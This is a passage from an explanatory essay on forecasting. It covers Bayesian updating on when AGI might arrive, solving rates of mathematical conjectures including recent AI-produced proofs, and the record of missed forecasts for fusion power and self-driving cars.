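| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
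| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

In the last column, the forecast rises with the first-trial probability until about 1/50 and then falls. Someone who began at 1/10 now gives AGI a lower chance than someone who began at 1/100, because after the failures the initially more optimistic forecaster thinks AGI is probably impossible.

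Davidson finds the jump to 67% implausible and treats it as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20. This is reasonable for AGI, since human brains show that general intelligence can exist. The argument would not work for the alchemists' attempt to turn lead into gold, where he would start with more weight on "impossible".

Adding "impossible" to a mixture can also lower the forecast by accident. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years. If a forecaster moves 20% to "impossible" but still believes the overall chance is 25%, the chance if AGI is possible has to be 31%, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/221. The forecast for 2027–2036 is then 2.5%, almost the same as the 2.6% without "impossible". Leaving the first-trial probability at 1/300 gives 2.0%, but it also lowers the overall chance within 100 years to 20%, which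 the forecaster may not have intended.

### When to refuse the new weights

The calculation is valid for a forecaster who really held the starting beliefs, but one who never took one of the hypotheses seriously should reject the result. Suppose a sceptic has always thought AGI equally likely to be hard or impossible, and includes the 5% hypothesis only to see it fail. The failures then raise the probability of "never" from 33% to 58%. But the sceptic's real starting probability was 50%, and the failures raise that only to 59%.

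If the only alternative to "impossible" is the hypothesis that nobody held, the final answer is also wrong. The 67% in Davidson's last row applies only to someone who, in 1956, would have given AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving within a year.

Dropping the easy hypothesis today because it failed is also a mistake. Davidson warns that the starting weights must not reflect the failures, since the update will count them. Some serious scientists in the 1950s believed that AI might arrive soon, so a mixture that starts then should include an easy hypothesis.

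A forecaster should also stop relying on elapsed time when evidence of progress distinguishes the easy hypothesis from the hard one much better. Two more years without AGI, 2025 and 2026, reduce the odds of the easy hypothesis (a 5% chance each year) against the hard one (0.5%) by only 9%. What AI systems did in those two years cancels that reduction if it is even 1.1 times as likely on the easy hypothesis as on the hard one.

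AI systems improved a great deal. METR, an organisation that tests them, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. METR has since lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Scores on the third ARC-AGI test also rose steeply between April and September 2026.

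Critics deny that such measures support a forecast. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, who finds it "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from METR's benchmark. Even an accurate benchmark may not distinguish between the hypotheses. Chess programs improved for decades before Deep Blue's victory, and would have done so whether AGI was easy or hard.

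A larger difficulty is that none of the three hypotheses describes what optimists now believe, which is that AGI was out of reach until computers became powerful enough. If they are right, failures before then are not evidence against their view. Suppose the forecaster of 1956 had given 10% to a fourth hypothesis, with no chance until 2020 and 10% a year from 2021, and 30% to each of the others. By the end of 2026 the fourth hypothesis would still have a weight of 9%, and the chance of AGI in 2027–2036 would be 8.4% instead of 2.6%. Davidson found something similar when he mixed a hypothesis that counts calendar years with one that starts counting only at 10^21 operations. The weight on the late start rose slightly by 2020, from 50% to 55%.

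The effect of the recent progress then depends on how much more likely it is under the late-start hypothesis than under the others.

| How many times as likely the progress is if AGI came within reach in 2021 | Weight on that hypothesis | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the progress tells us nothing) | 9% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 17% | 13% |
| 10 | 51% | 34% |

A forecaster who adds the late-start hypothesis and gives it a high weight because of the progress can't also multiply its odds by ten. Someone who thinks the right multiple is close to 1 should be able to name things that AI systems would have done in 2025 and 2026 if AGI had been within reach, but didn't do.

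## Compare the prior with how long open problems took to solve

Under a flat hazard, a problem that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be solved next year as one that has been open for 20. If waiting times follow a Pareto distribution, it is only about a tenth as likely. We can test both models on mathematical conjectures, because mathematicians have posed hundreds of them, most with a known starting date, and have solved many. The wait for AGI is a single case, so it can't show which model is right.

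### Counting the problems that are still open

An estimate of how quickly problems get solved needs to include the years that unsolved problems have been open. Suppose a list contains six problems. Mathematicians solved three of them after 10, 30 and 60 years, and the other three are still open after 20, 50 and 100 years. Together the six problems have been open for 270 years, and three solutions in 270 years is a rate of 1.1% a year. Averaging only the solved problems gives 33 years, or a rate of 3% a year, which is too high because it leaves out the 170 years that the other three have been open.

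An open problem has taken at least its present age to solve. The usual way to include such cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each age when someone solved a problem, the forecaster takes the problems that had reached that age unsolved, finds the fraction that stayed open, and multiplies the running estimate of the share still unsolved by that fraction. A problem that is still open drops out of the count at its present age.

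| Age | Problems that reached this age unsolved | Solved at this age | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 83% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 63% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 31% |

The forecaster then plots the share of problems still open against their age, with the share on a logarithmic scale. A constant hazard gives a straight line, and a hazard that falls with age gives a curve that becomes less steep.

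### What the lists of conjectures give

In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024, based on how long 18 other problems had taken to solve. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Readers objected that the sample left out unsolved problems.

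Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried again with Wikipedia's list of conjectures. They could date 144 of them, 60 solved and 84 open. Once they left out waits of less than 20 years, a flat rate of 1% a year, or an average wait of 100 years, fitted the data reasonably well. Three other distributions fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette say that with so little data it is nearly impossible to choose between them. One of the three was a lognormal distribution, whose hazard, with their fitted values, peaks at about 24 years and then falls. So they could not reject either a flat rate or a falling one.

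They ended by forecasting a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but 41% is what a constant 1% a year gives over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. They seem to have counted the years before 2012, when they wrote, even though the problem was still open then. Over the twelve years from 2012 to 2024, the chance is 11% at 1% a year, or about 13% if that rate grows by 2% a year along with the profession. The problem was still open at the end of 2024.

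Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator to conjectures that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. A constant hazard rate fit the data closely, with half of the conjectures still open after 117 years. That is a 0.6% chance of resolution each year, which matches the 1/170 that Davidson used for conjectures. Hisano and Sornette's estimate, also based on Wikipedia, is 1.7 times as high. At their rate of 1% a year, half of the problems would still be open after 69 years.

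Two other collections give similar rates. One is the website where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 problems in the catalogue, with 652 still open on 1 September 2026. Nearly all of them are between 30 and 95 years old, so a constant solving rate would have to be between 0.7% and 2.1% a year to leave that many open. The rate before AI systems began solving these problems must have been a little lower.

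The second collection is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000 with a prize of $1 million each. The institute chose problems that were open at the time, so only the years since 2000 count. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, and the seven had been open for a combined total of about 157 years, which gives a rate of 0.6% per problem per year. David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems is harder to use, because several are too vague for anyone to say whether they are solved.

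### Why the rate may look flatter than it is

Some lists contain only successes. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tabulates conjectures proved since 1960. The first four took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years to prove, an average of 42.5. Using that average as the expected wait gives a rate of 2.4% a year, well above the rates from lists that include open problems. Davidson's 11 research goals are flawed in the same way, because they also include only successes.

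Lists that do include open problems have subtler faults, and several of these hide a falling hazard rate. A conjecture proved within a year or two rarely becomes famous enough to be listed. Hisano and Sornette think their data badly undercount waits of between a few years and a few decades, which makes young problems look harder than they are. Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make old problems look easier than they are.

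The number of mathematicians has also grown. Hisano and Sornette use the world's population as a stand-in for it, and find that the number of conjectures rose by about 2% a year, close to the population's growth rate. More people are therefore available to work on a problem as it ages. If the hazard fell with a problem's age but rose with the number of mathematicians, it could look flat overall. Problems also attract effort as they age. The Riemann hypothesis was on Hilbert's list in 1900 and on the Clay Institute's a century later, partly because so many people had already failed to solve it.

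A flat curve from these lists is therefore weak evidence against the Lindy effect. The overall rate may also be too low for an ordinary problem because, as Bergal notes, especially hard conjectures are more likely to become notable.

An entry can also list a solved problem as open. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. In the terms used earlier, d is above zero even for published theorems.

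### A problem that has been open for 70 years

Suppose a conjecture has been open for 70 years. A constant 1% chance of a solution each year gives a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) in the next ten years. The time-invariant rule of Sevilla and Erdil gives 12.5% (10/80). The table adds other ages and priors, including the lognormal distribution and Davidson's formula with one virtual success.

| Prior | Open for 20 years | Open for 70 years | Open for 200 years |
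|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1% a year | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Flat 0.6% a year | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Lognormal, as Hisano and Sornette fitted it | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| Time-invariant rule | 33% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Davidson's formula, starting at 1/170 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 2.6% |

The flat 1% rate and the time-invariant rule give the same chance for a problem that has been open about 95 years, so they are close at 70 years mostly by coincidence. By the usual standards of statistical testing, telling them apart at 70 years would take more than 800 problems, watched for ten years. About 20 problems would be enough at 20 years, when the flat rate gives a 10% chance of a solution within ten years and the time-invariant rule gives 33%. But the lists undercount waits of about 20 years.

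Bergal's curve still gives some reason to prefer the lower figure for a famous conjecture of that age. If one in three were solved between ages 20 and 30, the share still open would drop sharply over those years, and a constant 0.6% would not fit the curve closely.

### AI systems and the Erdős problems

The two studies of Wikipedia conjectures end in 2012 and 2020. AI systems have since begun to solve problems that had been open for decades, but we can't tell how often they succeed from reports of successes alone. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He thought the models were good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones that nobody had bothered with.

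Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) addressed this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the list in advance. From the 652 open problems, Bloom chose 68 conjectures, three of them from a single problem, for their interest and difficulty. He required that any solution be worthy of a leading journal. A model passes only if it writes a valid proof or disproof in Lean. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

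With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. One was the first problem in the catalogue, which Erdős posed in 1931, at 18. It concerns how tightly a set of whole numbers can be packed if no two of its subsets have the same sum, and Astra showed that Erdős's guess was wrong. Across all attempts, the five solutions took over $220,000 of computing. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems produced nothing.

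By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and OpenAI had released many of the solutions at once. At a flat 1% a year, we would expect 0.17 solutions in three months, so the actual rate was about 100 times higher. The gap is more striking because Bloom picked problems that people had already tried hard to solve.

The 172 failures were a poor predictor of later results because they showed only what one model could do with a given budget. A stronger model could succeed where that one had failed.

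### OpenAI's manuscripts, and what others have checked

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Many claim full or partial solutions to open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, which is the denominator that Tao had found missing. The 372 groups equal about 9% of that number. If mathematicians solved a constant 1% of the problems each year, they would need more than nine years to solve that share.

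The 9% is probably too high. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and the company revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. If only those results hold up, the 9% drops to about 4%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, with some serious errors among those that have no Lean proof.

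Several mathematicians also told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. They suspect that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. A question that a model invents and answers in the same run was not open before the run, so it can't be counted as a long-open problem. Nobody can calculate a yearly rate from the release until someone sorts the 4,000 problems by age.

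A Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a valid solution. OpenAI also says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, so a forecaster should not count the Yang–Mills problem as solved yet.

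The Riemann hypothesis is a much safer case. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof, after dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, at least two more years and general acceptance before it considers awarding the prize. The wait since 1859 is therefore 167 years if it ends with the verified proof, and at least 169 if it ends when the institute's conditions are met.

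### Whether the old rate still holds

Counting Navier–Stokes, two of the six Millennium problems that were open at the start of 2026 were solved that year. If each had a 1% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of two or more in one year would be about 1 in 700. A single solution is much weaker evidence. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that researchers using Google's Gemini 4 Carbon have proved the three-dimensional case of a conjecture that Hugo Hadwiger posed in 1957, on covering a solid with smaller copies of itself. Someone who had given that a 10% chance over the next ten years was not necessarily wrong, since events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. But the number of solutions in a few months rules out the old rate, at least for problems that AI companies choose to attack.

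A forecaster could not have predicted this from the earlier waits. The 1% measured how fast people solved famous problems with the methods they had, and the tools then changed. For the same reason, a forecaster can't just replace 1% with the new rate. Of the 68 problems in the Epoch AI set, 51 were still open at the end of October. If a quarter of the remaining problems were solved every three months, each would have a 68% chance of being solved within a year. If the October release instead covered all the problems within reach, and the rate went back to 1% a year, the chance would be 1%.

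The problems still open are probably harder than the 17 already solved, which is a reason to expect fewer than a quarter to be solved each time, but better models are a reason to expect more. A forecaster won't have to wait long to tell the two extremes apart. Under the first, about 13 more problems would be solved by the end of January 2027, and under the second, most likely none.

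## Review forecasts that kept missing: fusion power and self-driving cars

Nobody had promised a date for solving the Erdős problems, so the burst of solutions in 2026 proved no forecaster wrong. Well-informed people have repeatedly named dates for fusion power and self-driving cars, and most of those dates have passed. A missed date is evidence both that the event may be harder to achieve than people thought and about how reliable the person who named the date is. A forecaster who confuses the two can become too pessimistic about a technology because its most vocal promoter made careless predictions.

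### Seventy years of fusion dates

A fusion reactor would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees and stay hot and dense long enough to burn. Most projects hold the fuel in place with magnets, while others crush a small pellet of it with lasers.

Early forecasts expected fusion power within about 25 years. In the early 1950s, the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer expected to know within four years whether anyone could control fusion, and to have something close to a prototype reactor within ten, according to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024). In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted fusion electricity in a couple of decades. When a reporter asked him again a couple of years later, he answered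 "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems. Power Magazine reports that the US Atomic Energy Commission's estimate in the 1950s was 25 years. A 1960 report cited in *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) predicted about 250 fusion plants in Europe within 20 years.

The next generation of forecasters gave later dates. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a forecast by David Rose from February 1968. He thought full-scale development could begin within five years and power might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or between 1993 and 2003. In 1971 the physicist Richard Post published a chart showing commercial fusion widely available by 1990, though OODA Loop notes that he hedged. Some forecasts were gloomier, and jokes about fusion tend to leave these out. An early Time report on a physicists' meeting in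 New York gave the consensus as "decades, perhaps generations away".

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that gave a number of years. They fitted a curve to the estimates for a first demonstration plant. On that curve, scientists' expected wait was 19.3 years thirty years ago, 28.3 years twenty years ago, 27.8 years ten years ago and 17.8 years when the paper was written. They conclude that "fusion is always 30 years away" is no longer true. Counting from 2022, where their data end, the expected dates were 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date therefore slipped by 19 years in the first decade, 10 in the second and not at all in the third.

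This good news depends on a curve that is not well supported. About a dozen of the 45 remarks are versions of the joke, such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy", which the researchers recorded as forecasts. Most of these are about commercial plants, so they affect the demonstration figures less. But the demonstration figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Extended forward, the curve reaches zero in about 2031. A straight line through the same remarks reaches zero in about 2105, and its slope is too slight to distinguish from no trend.

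### The 1976 plan and the money it needed

The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) deserves separate treatment because it made its forecast conditional on funding. It set out five funding paths and when each might produce a demonstration reactor.

| Path | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
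|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Growing, but slow enough to limit progress | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Ample, within reason | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Money only a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Every reasonable request met at once | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

These forecasts were conditional, and their conditions were not met. In 1977 the United States spent $316 million on fusion, according to IFP, close to the $304 million that path III called for. Path III required $410 million in 1978 and $879 million in 1988. Fumento, in *State of the Union*, notes that a 1980 law made a working demonstration plant a national goal. But funding fell rapidly after 1982, and *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* puts the average for 2000 to 2012 at $300 million to $400 million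 a year. That is roughly $100 million in 1978 dollars, which looks like path I. By 1990 US planners had moved the demonstration plant to about 2020, on condition that the yearly budget rise to $600 million, but it did not.

The planners' date of 1998 shouldn't count as a plain miss. It depended on funding that didn't come, so the forecast is untested, just as a year of paused research is not a full failure. The same caution applies to Post's 1971 article, reprinted as Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fusion* (2024), which presented fusion as possibly near "if we move now". The United States was then spending about $30 million a year on fusion.

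### Was it harder, or did nobody pay?

Money explains why no demonstration plant ran in 1998, but it can't explain the disappointments of machines that did get their money.

The 1950s fusion programme was well funded for its time, with US funding rising from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958. Spitzer's first machine reached only about half the temperature he expected, and the plasma, the hot gas of charged particles used as fuel, escaped far faster than theory predicted. In 1957 British researchers announced that they had achieved fusion in their ZETA machine, but they withdrew the claim a few months later.

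The large machines of the 1980s are a cleaner test. ERDA scheduled the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton for mid-1981, and it produced its first plasma in 1982, nearly on time. Its builders designed it to reach break-even, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as the heating puts in. Europe built the Joint European Torus (JET) with the same aim. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, report that JET's best result, in 1997, was 63% of break-even, and that no magnetic machine has beaten it since.

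Suppose a forecaster in 1976 gave even odds to two hypotheses, that the planners had judged the difficulty correctly and that fusion was much harder than they thought. With path I funding, a 1998 demonstration plant was very unlikely under either hypothesis, say 2% and 0.1%, so its absence barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.98/0.999. The chance that at least one of the two funded machines would reach break-even was perhaps 70% if the planners were right and 20% if fusion was much harder. Neither did, which multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.8 and lowers the chance that the planners were right from 50% to 27%. (The machines were too similar to count as two independent failures.) These percentages are guesses, but nearly all the evidence about difficulty comes from the machines that were built.

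Some supporters of the money explanation unintentionally weaken it. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* claims that fusion power would probably have started by the turn of the century if it had received $30 billion a year since 1980. In 1976, planners thought about $15 billion in total would be enough. Even adjusted for inflation, that is about two years of the proposed spending, so anyone who thinks fusion needed twenty such years must also think the planners badly misjudged the difficulty.

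Laser fusion has a similar record. According to *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022), the National Ignition Facility in California took about five years longer to build than planned, and then another decade to release 67% as much energy as its lasers delivered. In December 2022, it released about 50% more energy than the lasers delivered. Such a success should shorten forecasts, and this one did slightly. Flanakin (2025) quotes the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, as saying that a few decades of research could make a power plant possible, "not six or five as we used to say". The facility is still a long way from being a power station, because the lasers use far more electricity than they deliver to the pellet.

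ITER, the giant magnetic fusion machine that 35 nations are building in France, was funded but still fell behind schedule. Fusion Energy Timeline (2026), an unsigned online tracker, gives 2018 as its original date and 2039 as the current one. Those dates may not refer to the same milestone, since a machine can hold plasma years before it burns real fuel. A better starting point is a 2020 remark in the collection by Takeda and colleagues, which put the first burning plasma in 2035 at the earliest, 15 years away at the time. Six years later, the current date of 2039 is still 13 years away.

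### Updating Bhabha's forecast

The table compares two forecasters who start in 1955 with a median of 20 years, based on Bhabha's "couple of decades." One treats the yearly chance as known and constant at 3.4%, which gives that median. The other is unsure of the rate and uses Davidson's formula with one virtual success, so the median remaining wait is the starting median plus the number of years without success. The last column gives what people in the field said at the time.

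| Year | Median wait, rate known | Median wait, rate uncertain | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 20 years | 20 years | A couple of decades |
| 1968 | 20 | 33 | 25 to 35 |
| 1976 | 20 | 41 | 22, with ample money |
| 1992 | 20 | 57 | 19 |
| 2002 | 20 | 67 | 28 |
| 2012 | 20 | 77 | 28 |
| 2022 | 20 | 87 | 18 |

Rose's 1968 forecast was about right given the misses so far. Later forecasts stay close to the column for a known rate. A forecaster who is certain of a constant yearly chance can say "20 years away" forever without contradiction, as in the old joke about fusion. But under that rate, 67 years of failure had only a 10% chance, and nobody in 1955 had grounds to be certain of the rate.

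People in the field can reasonably reply that the formula leaves out the progress they had seen, such as hotter plasmas, better magnets and new companies. But there is also a selection effect, because few people who expected to wait 87 years would have chosen to work on fusion.

In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls from 60 years in plasma physics that the promised wait always matched the age of the research, so a programme that had run for 30 years was said to be 30 years from a reactor. That is Gott's rule, and fusion scientists would have been updating fairly well if they had followed it, but the remarks with known dates show shorter waits than he recalls.

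### What the companies promise now

Private companies have made their own fusion forecasts, and Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several that have expired. Helion expected to reach break-even by 2017. Tri Alpha, now TAE, expected a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed promised a small prototype within five years. Manheimer has said that all the fusion start-ups will fail, and he picked quotations to support that, so we can't use his list to estimate what share of company dates are wrong.

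A fairer test is to follow one company's date. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded in 2018 by researchers from MIT, is the best-funded private fusion company. Fabius Maximus' *The bright light of fusion might burn away climate doomsters’ fears* (2018) quotes its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, saying in March 2018 that it could put fusion power on the grid in 15 years, which would be 2033. In September 2026 the company said its first plant, in Virginia, would connect in the early 2030s, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). The grid date has not moved in eight years, which is unusual for fusion.

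Fusion's hard steps are still ahead. International Business Times' *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems* reports that Commonwealth has raised $4 billion and aims to pass break-even in 2027 with SPARC, a smaller machine now nearing completion. On the company's own blog, Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine has passed break-even so far and that SPARC will be the next. Another company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

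The outsider's formula in the last table gives a 10% chance of fusion electricity on the grid in the ten years from 2027. A forecaster who starts with that number can decide now how to update it when SPARC's result arrives. Suppose SPARC has a 70% chance of passing break-even by the end of 2027 if some fusion plant will be on the grid by 2036, and a 20% chance if none will. Success would then raise the 10% to 28%, and failure would lower it to 4%. The calculation leaves out the company's confidence, which would be much the same whether or not a plant will be on the grid by 2036.

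### Self-driving cars: the forecasts of 2014 to 2020

Forecasts for driverless cars looked less far ahead than those for fusion and came from people with more to sell. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made the most forecasts. From October 2014 to July 2020 he gave at least 15 dates for full autonomy, driverless taxis or a car that could drive itself across the United States, and missed all of them. Others in the industry were also wrong.

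| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Musk | A car its owner can sleep in, by 2023 | Missed |
| December 2015 | Musk | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
| August 2016 | Ford | Driverless cars in a ride service, in large numbers, in 2021 | Missed |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft's president | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Missed |
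| May 2017 | RethinkX, a think tank | 95% of US passenger miles in driverless fleets by 2030 | Not yet due |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis at scale in large cities in 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Musk | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Missed |

Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service, Cruise, in 2024. Self-driving technology was beginning to work around then, so anyone who judged it by these companies would have given up on it too soon.

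Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities with the service in September. By November, InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* put the number at 15, with more than a dozen others planned.

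Tesla launched its taxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in the car. By November 2026 it ran them without a monitor in five Texas cities and three Florida cities, though its cars in the San Francisco area still carried a supervisor. In China, the search company Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, and several rivals also run driverless taxis.

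### Arrival in some cities and arrival everywhere

Self-driving cars can be defensibly said to have arrived in 2020, in 2026 or not at all, because they arrive in stages. A single survival function for "self-driving cars" doesn't capture those stages.

| Event | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paying passengers ride without a driver in one city | Happened in 2020 |
| The same in 15 US cities | Happened in 2026 |
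| A car that can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions a person would drive in | Not yet |

As with the rival definitions of AGI, each stage needs its own prior, and the date of an early stage is evidence about the later ones. Waymo took six years to expand from one city to 15, which is some evidence about how long it might take to operate everywhere. But its rides grew tenfold in less than two of those years, so a straight-line extrapolation from the six years would be too slow.

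The amount of use matters too. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day. That is about one ride a day for every 770 Californians, and nearly half the miles carried no passenger. By then, a forecast that driverless rides would be "available" in California had come true, but not a forecast that they would be "normal".

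Stages can also reverse. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) explains that three of them had driven into a construction zone, and that the next day another tried to get round police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city. The survival function used so far covers only the first time something happens, which a later suspension doesn't change. A forecast of whether passengers will be able to take a freeway ride on 1 January 2028 needs both the chance that the service arrives and the chance that it is still running that day.

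### What Musk's misses teach about the car

In December 2015, Musk forecast "complete autonomy in approximately two years". If we read that as a median of two years, the formula used for Bhabha's forecast adds one year to the median wait for each year that passes without complete autonomy.

| Date | Median further wait after the misses | What Musk said |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 2 years | About two years |
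| November 2018 | 5 years | Next year |
| January 2021 | 7 years | This year |
| July 2023 | 9.5 years | Later this year |
| July 2025 | 11.5 years | By the end of the year, in certain places |

Musk predicted shorter waits for self-driving cars as his forecasts kept missing. In 2014 he predicted nine years, and from 2018 he rarely predicted much more than one.

The formula also does badly, but in the opposite direction. At the end of 2026, it gives a median wait of 13 more years and only a 7% chance for the next year. That chance seems too low for a company whose cars already carry passengers without a driver in eight cities. Elapsed time was a useful check on Musk's forecasts in 2018 or 2021, when outsiders had little other evidence, but by 2026 the cars' performance is better evidence.

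The 15 missed dates all concerned much the same event, so when it had not happened by the end of 2020, every earlier deadline was wrong. For a forecast of that event, the evidence is five years without full autonomy, not 15 separate failures of the technology.

### What they teach about Musk

The repetition matters when judging the forecaster, because he could have given a later date after each miss. Six of his forecasts, from December 2015, November 2018, July 2020, January 2021, April 2022 and May 2023, form a series in which he made each one after the previous deadline had passed.

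Suppose a listener in 2015 is 80% sure that Musk gives honest medians, which come true half the time, and 20% sure that he gives best-case dates, which come true one time in twenty. Three misses in a row have a probability of 12.5% under the first hypothesis and 86% under the second, so the listener's belief in honest medians falls from 80% to 37%. After six misses it is 8%. The listener can multiply the probabilities of the misses because Musk made each forecast knowing that the previous one had failed.

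Tesla's financial motive for optimism helps to explain why its forecasts kept missing. The company sold a package called Full Self-Driving for years before its cars could drive themselves, and its share price depended partly on the promise that they would. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over Tesla's statements about self-driving, accepting the company's argument that they were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Musk said in July 2023 that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again.

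How much Musk's next promise should change a forecast depends on how much more likely he would be to say "next year" if full autonomy really were a year away than if it were not. If he would say it 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, a forecaster who had 10% for next year should stay at about 10%. Going lower to punish him would be a mistake, because a worthless statement is not evidence against the event. Anyone who made that mistake and let Musk's record set their forecast for Waymo would have put Waymo's chances much too low.

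Some of Musk's dates are more reliable than others. In January 2025 he announced a paid Tesla service in Austin for June, and it opened on 22 June, though with safety monitors in the cars, which he had not mentioned. An organisation largely controls when it launches a service but not when an unsolved problem gets solved, so a good record on launches is not much reason to trust its forecasts about unsolved problems.

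### Do these records discount forecasts of AGI?

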